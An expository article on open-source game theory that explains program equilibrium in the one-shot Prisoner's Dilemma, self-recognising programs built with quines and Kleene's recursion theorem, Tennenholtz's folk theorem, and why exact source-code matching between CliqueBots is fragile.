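# How software agents can check that a counterparty runs the same program, and what cooperation this makes possible

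## Games between programs that read each other's code

Open-source game theory studies games in which players act through computer programs that can read each other's source code before acting. Each player commits to a program, which the other player's program can use as data, whereas in ordinary game theory a player's choice stays hidden until everyone has chosen. Two such programs can cooperate in a single encounter where ordinary players would not, and this cooperation is stable because neither player gains by submitting a different program. In the oldest method, each program checks that the other is a copy of itself. Much of the subject therefore concerns what it means for two programs to be the same, and whether a program can check this.

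Several people arrived at the idea independently. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament in which every contestant is a program that receives its opponent's program as data. As the article went to press, he learned that the economist R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the general definition of program equilibrium and introduced the term, which most later work uses. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the field open-source game theory and apply it to institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws.

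### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which will serve as the *base game*. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Tennenholtz has in mind two programmers who each decide whether to open some disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, but each would most like to keep their own space closed while the other's is open. These are the payoffs in Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, with player 1's payoff first:

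| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is one point better either way, so player 1 doesn't need to predict player 2's choice or assume that player 2 is rational. Game theorists say that defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. The same reasoning holds for player 2, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Howard lists two further arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Defecting also guarantees at least 1, while cooperating may yield 0.

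Repeated play can change this result, because a player can punish a defection in a later round (though not if both know in advance how many rounds there will be). In a single round, there is no later chance to punish. Each player would like to make their own commitment contingent on the other's, as *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) puts it, but the base game offers no such move.

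Howard traces an old informal argument for cooperating anyway to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. If the two players are alike and in the same position, they will reason alike and make the same choice, so the real choice is between 3 each and 1 each. Howard found the argument unusual and declined to discuss the questions it raises about free will and backwards causation. He replaced the players with programs, for which "alike" can have an exact meaning.

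### The program game

The *program game* adds a layer on top of the base game:

1. Each player picks a program from an agreed set and submits it, without knowing what the other will submit.
2. A computer runs each program, with the other program's source text as input.
3. Each program outputs a move, C or D.
4. The two moves determine the payoffs, by the table above.

The notation p(q) means the move that program p outputs when it reads the text of program q. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, the moves are p(q) and q(p), and player 1 receives u₁(p(q), q(p)), where u₁ is player 1's payoff in the base game. Critch and colleagues start with two very simple programs. CooperateBot ignores its input and outputs C, and DefectBot ignores its input and outputs D. When the two play each other, CooperateBot gets 0 and DefectBot gets 4. If players could submit only these two programs, the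 program game would be the same as the base game, because picking a constant program amounts to picking a move. The program game differs from the base game only when players can also submit programs that use what they read.

Some versions also give each program its own source text. Oesterheld notes that the results do not depend on this, because a programmer can write a program that reproduces its own text (a *quine*).

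Step 3 assumes that the programs halt. A program *halts* on an input if its run on that input ends, and many programs do not. Howard considers an obvious plan for his tournament, which is to run the opponent's program to see its move and then choose. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on without end, so neither produces a move. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by using a language without loops, in which every program halts. Howard limits the time or the number of steps. Oesterheld assumes either that all programs halt or that the rules assign a default move, say D, to one that does not. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, admit only a *mutually halting* set, in which every program halts with a legal move against every program in the set, including itself. A ban on loops or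 a time limit also restricts what a program can determine about its opponent.

### Program equilibrium

A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one while the other's program stays fixed. In symbols, (p, q) is a program equilibrium if, for every program r that player 1 could submit instead,

u₁(r(q), q(r)) ≤ u₁(p(q), q(p)),

and the same holds with the roles exchanged. As Tennenholtz remarks, this is just Nash equilibrium applied to the game of choosing programs.

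When player 1 considers switching from C to D in the base game, player 2's *move* stays fixed, so player 1 compares two cells in one column. In the program game, player 2's *program* stays fixed instead, and a program is a rule that assigns a move to every text it might read. The replacement r therefore appears twice on the left of the inequality, as the program that player 1 now runs and as the text that player 2's program now reads. So switching from p to r can change player 2's move from C to D, and player 1 then compares 3 with 1 instead of 3 with 4. Player 2 doesn't need to notice the switch or react to it, because player 2's program already specifies the response.

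This is also why DefectBot is not a dominant choice. It still does better than CooperateBot against any given move, but the set can include programs against which DefectBot earns 1 and another program earns 3.

If programs p and q cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3. A player can do better only by getting 4, which requires a program that defects while the other player's program cooperates. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium exactly when no available program can defect against p or q and still receive its cooperation. A pair of CliqueBots, programs that cooperate only with an exact copy of their own text, meets this condition, but a pair of CooperateBots does not, because DefectBot gets 4 against either of them.

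Mutual defection between two DefectBots is still an equilibrium, because neither player can get more than 1 against a program that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which the players do not randomise can be reproduced as an equilibrium of the program game by a pair of constant programs. Access to source code adds cooperative equilibria without removing mutual defection, so proving that programs can cooperate in equilibrium does not show that they will.

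In this literature, "cooperative" describes programs that reach mutual cooperation, the outcome (C, C). This sense is unrelated to cooperative game theory, which studies the coalitions that players form when they can make binding agreements. Program games belong to non-cooperative game theory because each player chooses a program alone, without a binding agreement.

### One program, many texts

Tennenholtz credits the basic trick to John von Neumann, who explained in his early work on computer design that a program has two roles. It is a set of instructions for a machine to carry out, and it is also a file that other programs, or the program itself, can read and compare. Van der Hoek and colleagues make the distinction formal. A program text is a string of symbols. What the text defines is a function, which takes texts as inputs and returns a move. Many texts can define the same function,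 and here are two that do:

```
def play(opponent):
    return "C" if len(opponent) < 100 else "D"

def play(opponent):
    return "C" if len(opponent) < 100 else "D"  # this comment changes nothing except the length of the text
```

The first two lines are one program and the last two are another. Each cooperates if the opponent's text is under 100 characters long and defects otherwise. The computer ignores whatever follows the # sign. The programs lack *textual identity* because they are different strings, one of 66 characters and one of 128, but they have *behavioural equivalence* because they give the same output on every input.

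One might expect behaviourally equivalent programs to fare equally well. They need not, because the opponent reads the text. These are player 1's payoffs when both players choose from this pair:

| Player 1 submits | Player 2 submits the short text | Player 2 submits the long text |
|---|---|---|
| **the short text** | 3 | 4 |
| **the long text** | 0 | 1 |

When the short program meets the long one, it reads 128 characters and defects, while the long program reads 66 characters and cooperates. The two compute the same function and make opposite moves. (Neither is a good program to submit. A DefectBot fits easily into 100 characters and would take 4 from both.)

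Having programs respond to texts, rather than directly to each other's rules of behaviour, also avoids circularity. Players cannot be allowed to choose any rule at all for responding to the other player's rule, because no collection can contain every rule for responding to its own members. There are always more ways of assigning C or D to the members of a collection than there are members. Texts avoid this problem. Each is a finite string over a finite alphabet, so one can list them all, shorter ones first and alphabetically within each length, and number each text by its place in the list. Logicians call such numbers Gödel numbers. Howard took the idea for his tournament from the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. The numbering also makes any question about programs a question about whole numbers, which can be studied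 using the mathematical theory of what machines can compute.

### What a program might check about its opponent

Van der Hoek and colleagues give pseudocode for three conditions that a program could test for before cooperating. The conditions are easy to confuse, but some are far harder to test for than others.

A program can check whether its opponent's text is the same as its own by comparing the two strings symbol by symbol until it finds a difference or reaches the end. This check always finishes, and quickly. If the texts are the same and the programs do not randomise, their moves must also be the same, because p(q) and q(p) are then both p(p). Either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each. For such programs, Rapoport's premise that both players will choose the same move therefore follows from their having the same code. Identical programs can still defect against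 each other, as two DefectBots do.

A program could check whether its opponent behaves the same way it does on all inputs. This seems more sensible than comparing source text, since stray spaces and comments don't matter, but it is far harder. There are infinitely many possible inputs, so testing them one by one can never confirm that the two programs always behave the same way. Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that the question is in general undecidable. A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if one fixed procedure always halts and gives the correct answer in every case. Whether a number is prime is decidable, and so is whether two texts are identical. Whether a given program halts on a given input is undecidable, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. Running a program that halts will eventually show that it does, but if it is still running, waiting longer cannot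 confirm that it will never halt.

Undecidability means that no procedure works for every case, but many individual cases are easy. Anyone who knows what a comment is can see that the two programs above behave alike. A decidable question, on the other hand, may still be hopeless in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes that some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. Even if two programs are known to behave alike, they may not get the same result. The short and long programs are equivalent on every input, yet they ended up with 4 and 0.

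A program p may need to determine whether its opponent q will cooperate with it, that is, whether q(p) = C. This concerns only q's output on p's own text, and it directly affects p's payoff. An opponent can cooperate without resembling p at all, as CooperateBot does. An outside observer can find the answer by running q on p, provided the programs halt. This is harder for p, because it needs the answer before it moves, and q may be trying to predict p's move in the same way. A rule that admits only mutually halting programs excludes pairs that would simulate each other forever, but it does not specify what p should do instead.

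A program needs its own text to check whether the opponent's text matches it, or to predict the opponent's move against it. When the rules supply only the opponent's code, the program has to get its own text from within itself. It cannot simply contain a full quotation of itself, because any text quoted inside a program is shorter than the whole program.

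## How a program refers to its own code

CliqueBot's rule is easy to state: cooperate if the opponent's text equals this program's text, and otherwise defect. It is harder to write as a program. A first attempt might look like this:

```
def play(opponent):
    return "C" if opponent == "..." else "D"
```

The program's whole text should go where the dots are, but that text includes the quotation itself. Pasting in the current text makes the program longer, so the quotation is no longer complete. Each update to the quotation lengthens the program again, so a program that contained a complete quotation of itself would need infinitely many characters.

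Fortunately, a program doesn't have to contain its own text. It only has to contain enough to compute it.

### A program that prints itself

A quine stores a template of itself as data and uses that data twice. Here is one in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a string in `s`. The string is a template for the whole program, with the placeholder `%r` where the quoted string belongs. In the second line, `s % s` inserts `s` into its own placeholder. Python adds quotation marks around the inserted string, and turns the template's `\n` into a line break and its `%%` into a single `%`. The output therefore matches the program exactly, with `s = ` followed by the template in quotation marks, a line break and `print(s % s)`.

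The template is shorter than the program, so the program can contain it. The template lacks only a quotation of itself, which the program produces by putting quotation marks around the template. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) mentions an 80-character quine in C.

John von Neumann used the same arrangement in the 1940s to design a machine that builds copies of itself from loose parts. The machine carries a blueprint on a tape. A copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, a constructor follows the instructions on one copy to build a new machine, and a controller attaches the other copy to the new machine. The blueprint doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because the copier duplicates it. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) match these components to those of a quine.

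### From printing to recognising

To turn the quine into a player, replace the print instruction with a function that compares the rebuilt text with the opponent's, and make the same replacement inside the template:

```
s = 's = %r\ndef play(opponent):\n    me = s %% s\n    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"'
def play(opponent):
    me = s % s
    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"
```

The first line is again a template for the whole program. The second line starts the function that the tournament computer will call with the opponent's text. The third line fills the template with itself and stores the result, which is the program's own text, under the name `me`. The last line applies CliqueBot's rule. The program receives only the opponent's text, and it cooperates with exactly one opponent. (The file must end right after the last quotation mark, since even one extra line break would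 make it a different text.)

Howard built such a program in 1988, for players who likewise receive only the opponent's program. He first described the algorithm in English, as some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. A reader who follows the instructions checks that a proposed text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is that passage again, in quotation marks. The algorithm itself is the only text that passes this check.

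His BASIC version has 37 numbered lines. Lines 10 to 180 are instructions. Lines 190 to 360 repeat those 18 lines, each after the word DATA, which makes BASIC store the rest of the line instead of executing it. Line 370 is END. The program reads its opponent one line at a time and goes through the stored lines twice. On the first pass, it puts a line number in front of each stored line and compares the result with the opponent's line, which checks lines 10 to 180. On the second pass, it also inserts the word DATA after the line number, which checks lines 190 to 360. It then checks that the last line is END. It prints "Different Program" and stops at the first mismatch, or prints "Same Program" if there is none.

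The program Howard printed recognises copies of itself but doesn't choose a move. Making it play C against a copy and D against any other program gives the strategy he calls MIRROR, which is the same as CliqueBot. He mentions an earlier attempt by J. Graaskamp in Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Graaskamp's program tried to recognise a copy of itself from the other player's first 56 moves, which is impossible in a game with only one move.

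Oesterheld cites McAfee's 1984 paper, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions", and Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) for the use of quines in program games. Rubinstein's players don't receive their own descriptions either. He thinks it less natural to assume that they do, but adds that this would not change the essence of his results.

Rubinstein gives two self-recognising algorithms in words. One is a single sentence, made of two copies of the same clause joined by the word "is". A machine following it prints C if the input has the clause both before and after the third "is", and D otherwise. The clause contains "is" twice, so the third "is" joins the two copies. The other algorithm is a list of four commands. The first command writes a text on the machine's tape, and the other three check whether the opponent consists of that same command followed by the text. In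 print, the copy for the tape has "Write this on the tape" where the command itself has "Write this text on the tape". Taken literally, the algorithm would fail to recognise its own copy and would print D. The slip doesn't affect Rubinstein's argument, but it shows how exact the match has to be.

According to Rubinstein, the construction shows that "I play C if and only if my opponent is like me" makes sense as a justification for cooperating, since a machine can carry out that rule, while two similar justifications run into trouble. "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C" does not determine a move when both players follow it. "I play C because otherwise my opponent will play D" requires each player to know the opponent's intentions, which depend on that player's own action.

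### The recursion theorem

The template trick works for any computable rule, not just for printing and comparing. Stephen Kleene proved this in the 1930s, in a result now known as the recursion theorem. Write φₑ(x) for the output of program e on input x. The theorem, in the form used by Nakayama (2000), in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, is this:

For every computable function f(e, x), there is a program e such that φₑ(x) = f(e, x) for every input x.

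If f gives no output for some x because its computation never ends, program e gives none either. One can think of f as a rule with a blank for "this program's own code". The theorem provides a program that follows the rule with its own code in the blank.

The proof, which Fenner sets out for Turing machines, takes four steps:

1. For any program text m, let d(m) be the text of this program: "On input x, run m on m and call the result r. Then compute f(r, x)."
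2. Getting from m to d(m) only requires writing m into a fixed form, without running it. So some program carries out this conversion. Call its text F. When F runs on any text m, it outputs d(m).
3. Let e be d(F). By step 1, with F in place of m, program e does the following: on input x, it runs F on F, calls the result r, and computes f(r, x).
4. By step 2, running F on F gives d(F), which is e. So r is e, and program e computes f(e, x).

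Mathematicians call this a diagonal construction. In a table with programs down the side and inputs along the top, the cases in which a program runs on its own text lie on the diagonal. Running F on F corresponds to `s % s` in the Python programs. Program e computes its own description in the first part of its run because, as Fenner stresses, no machine starts out with one.

The self-recognising player now follows from one choice of f. Let

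f(e, y) = C if y = e, and D if y ≠ e.

This function compares two texts and involves no self-reference. A computer can always make such a comparison, so the function is computable. By the theorem, there is therefore a program e that outputs C when its input is e and D on every other input. Nakayama calls such a program a self-recognising player and remarks that it behaves as if it knew its own number in the list of all programs, although nobody has given it that number.

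Fenner also proves two extensions that matter for program games. First, the step from f to e is mechanical, so a single program can carry it out for every rule. A programming language could therefore offer a keyword for "this program's text", and a translator could remove the keyword before the player submits the program.

The second, due to the logician Raymond Smullyan, concerns two programs that refer to each other. For any two computable rules, there are programs R and S such that R follows the first rule, S follows the second, and both can use the texts of R and S. Howard described such a pair, programs P and Q, which cooperate with each other although neither recognises a copy of itself. He compared their cooperation to symbiosis between unrelated species. Rubinstein asks readers to construct a similar pair as an exercise.

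The theorem gives a program access to its own text, but it doesn't guarantee that the program halts. One of Fenner's exercises includes the rule "on input w, run this program on w". A program that follows this rule exists, and it runs forever. Two programs that simulate each other also run forever, even though each has access to its own text.

### When the rules supply the program's own text

Other authors avoid the construction by changing what a program receives. In Tennenholtz's language, P1 and P2 stand for the texts of the two players' programs, and CliqueBot becomes "if P1 = P2, cooperate, otherwise defect". This program doesn't need to determine which text is its own. For games with any number of players, he adds the keywords MY PROGRAM, which stands for the program's own text, and MY INDEX, which stands for the number of the player who submitted it.

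The recursion theorem can replace MY PROGRAM but not MY INDEX. If every player submits the same text, nothing in it indicates whether it is acting for player 1 or player 2. This doesn't matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both CliqueBots play C, but it matters in a game where the agreed outcome assigns different moves to different players. In such a game, either the rules must provide each program with its player's index, or the players must submit different programs that recognise each other, as Howard's P and Q do.

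In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) gives each program both programs' code as input. He leaves open whether Kleene's theorem could make a program's own code unnecessary as an input. For any program that expects both codes, the theorem yields a program that makes the same moves given only the opponent's code. But in Fortnow's model every step of computation slightly reduces a player's payoff, and the new program needs extra steps to rebuild its own code. Because the theorem doesn't address running time, it doesn't by itself show that his equilibria would still be equilibria after this change.

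### What a quine costs

If the rules supplied each program's own text under the name `me`, a two-line CliqueBot would be enough:

```
def play(opponent, me):
    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"
```

This has 65 characters, and the self-recognising player above has 170. Most of the difference comes from writing the instructions twice, once to run and once inside the template. For a long program, this method roughly doubles the length. Zhang and colleagues treat such doubling as inherent in self-referential programs, but it is avoidable in a language that can execute a string. The following player stores its instructions once, as data, and then runs the data:

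```
s = 'def play(opponent):\n    return "C" if opponent == "s = %r\\nexec(s)" % s else "D"'
exec(s)
```

It has 96 characters, 31 more than the version that receives its own text. A much longer program could use the same wrapper with only a few dozen extra characters, plus some for symbols, such as line breaks, that take more characters to write inside quotation marks.

The check takes little time too. The 170-character player writes out 170 characters to rebuild its text, then compares at most that many with the opponent's. The work grows in proportion to the program's own length, however long the opponent is. A program takes more time if it repeatedly runs its own text instead of just comparing it. Fenner's example is a factorial program that calls itself through the recursion theorem, which he describes as inefficient.

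A carelessly constructed program can take far longer to obtain its own code than a quine, which produces its code in one short step. In one of his results, Rubinstein needs a machine that can work out how any opponent will respond to it. To obtain its own description, the machine goes through a list of all machines and applies the self-recognition test to each until it finds itself. This proves that such a machine exists, which is all he needs, but the method is hopeless in practice. If the list ran through all texts in order of length, a 170-character program would come after more than 10³⁰⁰ shorter texts.

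### Many self-recognising programs, and no mutual recognition

There are infinitely many self-recognising programs. Howard explains that another can be made from his own by adding spaces to one of the instructions and changing the matching DATA line in the same way. In the Python player, renaming the variable `me` to `my` in both the instructions and the template produces a new program that rebuilds its own text correctly and cooperates with its copies.

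A self-recognising program cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, so two that differ by even one character defect against each other and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Howard describes the resulting population as one in which programs cooperate within a type but not across types, even when the types differ only slightly.

A different problem arises if the programmer renames the variable in the instructions and forgets the template. The program still runs, but the text it rebuilds is that of the original player. It therefore cooperates with the original and defects against its own copies. These are the payoffs to the program in each row, using the same Prisoner's Dilemma as before:

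| | Against the original | Against the half-renamed program | Against the fully renamed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **Half-renamed** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Fully renamed** | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The half-renamed program is behaviourally equivalent to the original, since both cooperate only with the original's text. When they meet, the half-renamed program cooperates and the original defects, so the half-renamed program loses 4 to 0. Nakayama calls such a program self-sacrificing and proves that every self-recognising program has one. Any other text that computes the same function qualifies, so adding a comment to the original is enough to produce one. The fully renamed program computes a different function because it cooperates with a different text.

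Nakayama regards the self-recognising player as inefficient for this reason, and defines programs that also accept certain variants of themselves as kin. With CliqueBot, however, two players who want to cooperate must submit identical text, including the spaces. A quine does not protect against copying errors, because it never compares the text it rebuilds with the text that is running.

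## Cooperation by comparing source text

Once a program can obtain its own text, CliqueBot's rule takes a single comparison:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent = MY PROGRAM: play C
    otherwise: play D
```

MY PROGRAM again stands for the program's own text. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) chose the name CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* because the program cooperates only with the "clique" of programs identical to itself.

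### Why two copies are an equilibrium

Let c be CliqueBot's text. If both players submit c, the texts match, both programs play C, and each player gets 3. Suppose player 1 instead submits a different text r while player 2 keeps c. Player 2's program compares r with c and plays D. Player 1 then gets 0 if r plays C, 1 if r plays D, and an expected payoff between 0 and 1 if r randomises. The same argument applies to player 2, so a player who switches alone gets at least 2 less, and the pair (c, c) is a program equilibrium.

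The proof would still hold if the temptation payoff were 4 million instead of 4, because a player who switches never receives it. Duclaux and colleagues show that in any Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is always below the payoff for mutual cooperation. The opponent's computing power doesn't matter either. A program could predict CliqueBot's move perfectly by simulating it, but that move would still be D.

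The proof needs only string comparison. CliqueBot doesn't run the opponent's program or work out what it will do, and it defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even one that is certain to cooperate. It cooperates only when the texts match, and a copy that receives the same input makes the same move, so CliqueBot never plays C while its opponent plays D. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property *unexploitable*.

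Matching only part of the text would not guarantee this. Howard compares program matching to the "green-beard effect" in evolutionary biology, where a gene gives its carriers a visible label and also makes them help others who have it. Mutants can carry the label without helping. CliqueBot's label is its whole program, so nobody can change the behaviour and keep the label.

### One text for any number of players

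With two players, it is obvious whose text to blame for a mismatch. With three or more, the programs have to identify the player who deviated, and they may need to make different moves to punish that player. Tennenholtz does this with one shared text that every player submits. The text contains the agreed move for each player. For each player i, it also contains the moves by which the others can hold player i to the *minimax value*, the lowest payoff they can impose if player i responds as well as possible. The keyword MY INDEX tells each copy which player it serves. For three players, the instructions amount to this:

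```
if player 1's text ≠ MY PROGRAM: play punishment(1, MY INDEX) and stop
if player 2's text ≠ MY PROGRAM: play punishment(2, MY INDEX) and stop
if player 3's text ≠ MY PROGRAM: play punishment(3, MY INDEX) and stop
play agreed(MY INDEX)
```

Here punishment(2, 1) is player 1's part in punishing player 2. If all the texts match, every copy reaches the last line and plays its agreed move. If one player submits a different text, all the other copies stop at the same line and punish that player together.

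*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a game that shows why the copies need separate instructions. Players 2 and 3 each choose between cooperating, which gives 3 to all three players, and defecting, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can cooperate, which doesn't change the payoffs, or punish Player 2 or Player 3, which transfers 3 from the punished player to the other of the two.

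If all three cooperate, each gets 6. This is not a Nash equilibrium of the base game, because player 2 could defect and get 11, 8 from defecting and 3 from player 3's cooperation. Neither of the other players can make defecting unprofitable alone, since player 2 still gets 8 if only player 3 defects in response or only player 1 punishes player 2. If both respond, player 2 gets 5 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 2's minimax value is therefore 5, and by symmetry so is player 3's. Player 1's is 0, because the other two can defect and player 1's own move never changes player 1's payoff.

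The shared text therefore contains these moves:

| Texts | Player 1's copy | Player 2's copy | Player 3's copy | Most the deviator can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All match** | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | no deviator; each player gets 6 |
| **Only player 1's differs** | – | defect | defect | 0 |
| **Only player 2's differs** | punish 2 | – | defect | 5 |
| **Only player 3's differs** | punish 3 | defect | – | 5 |

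Each player gets 6 by submitting the shared text and at most 5 by submitting anything else, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium of this game too.

Like any Nash equilibrium, the equilibrium only rules out gains from deviating alone. If players 2 and 3 both submit DefectBot, player 1's copy reaches player 2's text first and punishes player 2. Player 2 then gets 5 and player 3 gets 11, for a total of 16 instead of 12. If the rules allowed payments, player 3 could profit by paying player 2 to join in.

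### The folk theorem

The same construction works in every game with finitely many players and moves. Tennenholtz's folk theorem states:

A set of payoffs, one for each player, can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if it is *feasible* and *individually rational*.

Payoffs are feasible if the players can obtain them, on average, by some choice of moves, where each player may randomise independently of the others. They are individually rational if each player gets at least the minimax value. (A finite text can state probabilities only to limited precision, so some payoffs are reachable only approximately.)

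One half of the theorem follows from the shared text when its list of agreed moves contains the desired moves. A player who submits any other text gets at most the minimax value, which is no more than the agreed payoff, so no player gains by deviating.

For the other half, suppose that some program equilibrium gave player i less than the minimax value. In Tennenholtz's language, a program can use the submitted texts only to test whether they are equal. So if player i submits a text that nobody else has submitted, the other programs respond in the same way whatever that text does. Player i can choose such a text that makes the best move against this response, which earns at least the minimax value. Player i would gain by switching, so the original programs were not an equilibrium.

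Folk theorems were already familiar from repeated games, where players punish a deviation in later rounds. A program game has only one round, but the programs compare texts before they move, so they can punish a deviation in that same round.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's minimax value is 1. The theorem therefore covers mutual cooperation, mutual defection and some lopsided agreements. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first gets 1.8 on average and the second gets 3.4. Both get more than 1, so neither gains by deviating and triggering defection. One player can't always cooperate while the other always defects, because the cooperator would get 0, which is less than 1. The theorem doesn't say which of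 the possible agreements the players will choose.

### Why the language has no loops

In an equilibrium, no player could get a higher payoff by switching to another available program, so checking for one requires a payoff for every alternative. Against a program that runs forever, CliqueBot would play D but the other program would never make a move, and the payoff table has no entry for that. Tennenholtz's ban on loops rules out such programs and also pairs that would simulate each other forever.

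Programs in Tennenholtz's language can store a move, test whether two things are equal, branch on the result, and play a move, possibly at random. Every program reaches a move after a limited number of steps. Comparing two texts is a single built-in operation, whereas in most languages it requires a loop over their characters. A player who submits a text that breaks the language's rules gets a payoff worse than any in the game.

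CliqueBot doesn't depend on the ban, since its comparison always ends. Tennenholtz notes that other languages would also work, provided each program reaches a move whatever the other players submit. However, a richer language can change which payoffs are possible. In a game where two players each show one side of a coin and player 1 wins if the sides match, player 1 can win half the time by choosing at random, whatever player 2 does. In Fortnow's model, which allows loops but requires each program to be deterministic, player 2's program can simulate player 1's and always show the other side. Player 2 can therefore threaten to make player 1 lose every time, which is a harsher punishment than any Tennenholtz's programs can impose in this game.

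### When the texts differ

The proof assumes that one player has submitted CliqueBot, and compares the other player's submitting exactly the same text with submitting something else. It doesn't explain how the two players arrived at the same text.

Versions of the program that differ only in a comment or a variable name defect against each other. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a version in C++ and one in Python do too. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a programmer who writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". This is the original rule with its two halves swapped, but the text is different, so the two programs defect against each other. Filan adds that they also behave differently, since they cooperate with different texts, so even a perfect test for behavioural equivalence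 would distinguish them.

The cost is easy to calculate. Suppose that k versions of CliqueBot are equally common and that each player picks one without knowing the other's choice. The versions match with probability 1/k, in which case each player gets 3. Otherwise each gets 1. The expected payoff is

(1/k) × 3 + (1 − 1/k) × 1 = 1 + 2/k.

Each player's expected payoff is 3 with one version, 2 with two, and 1.2 with ten. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 more than mutual defection, so having ten versions removes 90% of the gain, even though every player wants to cooperate and has submitted a program designed to do so. Adding players makes a match less likely, because all the texts must be the same. Three players choosing at random among ten versions would all pick the same one only 1% of the time.

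Real versions are unlikely to be equally common. If a fraction q of players use a version, each of them gets 1 + 2q on average. Suppose one version has 55% of the players and nine others have 5% each. Players of the common version get 2.1, players of a rare one get 1.1, and the average across all players is 1.65. Everyone therefore does best by copying the most popular version, and a widely published text could become the standard. If two players have different versions, either would gain by switching to the other's, but if both switch at once, their versions still differ.

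In games with more than two players, a mismatch can also hurt someone whose program is correct. Suppose that in the three-player game, player 2 accidentally adds a space to the shared text. The other two programs treat this as a deviation, so player 1's program punishes player 2 and player 3's program defects. Player 2's program also finds that player 1's text differs from its own, and defects to punish player 1. Player 1 gets 0, player 2 gets 5 and player 3 gets 11, instead of 6 each. If player 3 distributes the text, player 3 therefore has a reason to send player 2 a faulty copy.

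Barasz and colleagues warn that a population of such programs would resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice". Much of the later research is on programs that can cooperate without having identical texts, by comparing texts more loosely, proving what the opponent will do, or simulating the opponent.

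### Defection against everyone else

Even if there were only one version of CliqueBot, players might not use it. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, and if only one player switches from DefectBot to CliqueBot, that player still gets 1. A player gains by switching only if the other player switches too.

A few CliqueBots can outscore a larger number of programs that always defect, provided the CliqueBots are exact copies of one another. Howard imagines a tournament with five CliqueBots and five defectors, in which every program plays each of the others once. In his version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each program 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1. Each CliqueBot meets four copies and five defectors and scores 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13 points, while each defector scores 9. With only two CliqueBots and eight defectors, each CliqueBot would still score 10 points to each defector's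 9. Howard also argues that once everyone uses exactly the same CliqueBot, a small group of invading programs would do badly and die out.

CliqueBot also defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates whatever its opponent does. Barasz and colleagues think that defecting against an unconditional cooperator is correct, and illustrate this with a joking example about a person who has a cold. The virus could gain a small chance of causing a full outbreak by mutating to make its host much sicker, but it doesn't. Formally, the person and the virus are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

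The argument for defecting against CooperateBot is persuasive as far as the player's own payoff goes, since CliqueBot gets 4 by defecting and would get only 3 by cooperating. But CliqueBot also defects against every other program whose text differs from its own. If an opponent cooperates with CliqueBot exactly when CliqueBot cooperates with it, CliqueBot defects and gets 1, when cooperating would have earned it 3. CliqueBot can't distinguish this opponent from CooperateBot or DefectBot because it checks only whether the opponent's text matches its own.

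### When exact matching is enough

If the players can talk beforehand, most of these problems disappear. As Oesterheld says in the interview, one player can show the other a program and ask them to submit the same one. They can compare drafts before submitting, which would catch a stray space.

Such an agreement needs no outside enforcement. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate gives little assurance, because each player gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it. But if the players promise to submit CliqueBot, a player who expects the other to keep the promise gets 3 by keeping it too and at most 1 by breaking it. If the other player breaks it anyway, CliqueBot defects, so the player who kept the promise still gets at least 1, which is the most any player can guarantee in this game.

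The check also takes little computation, and its result is certain. It works even if nobody understands the opponent's code, and no program that would defect can pass as a copy. A looser test would need to keep these advantages while accepting more programs.

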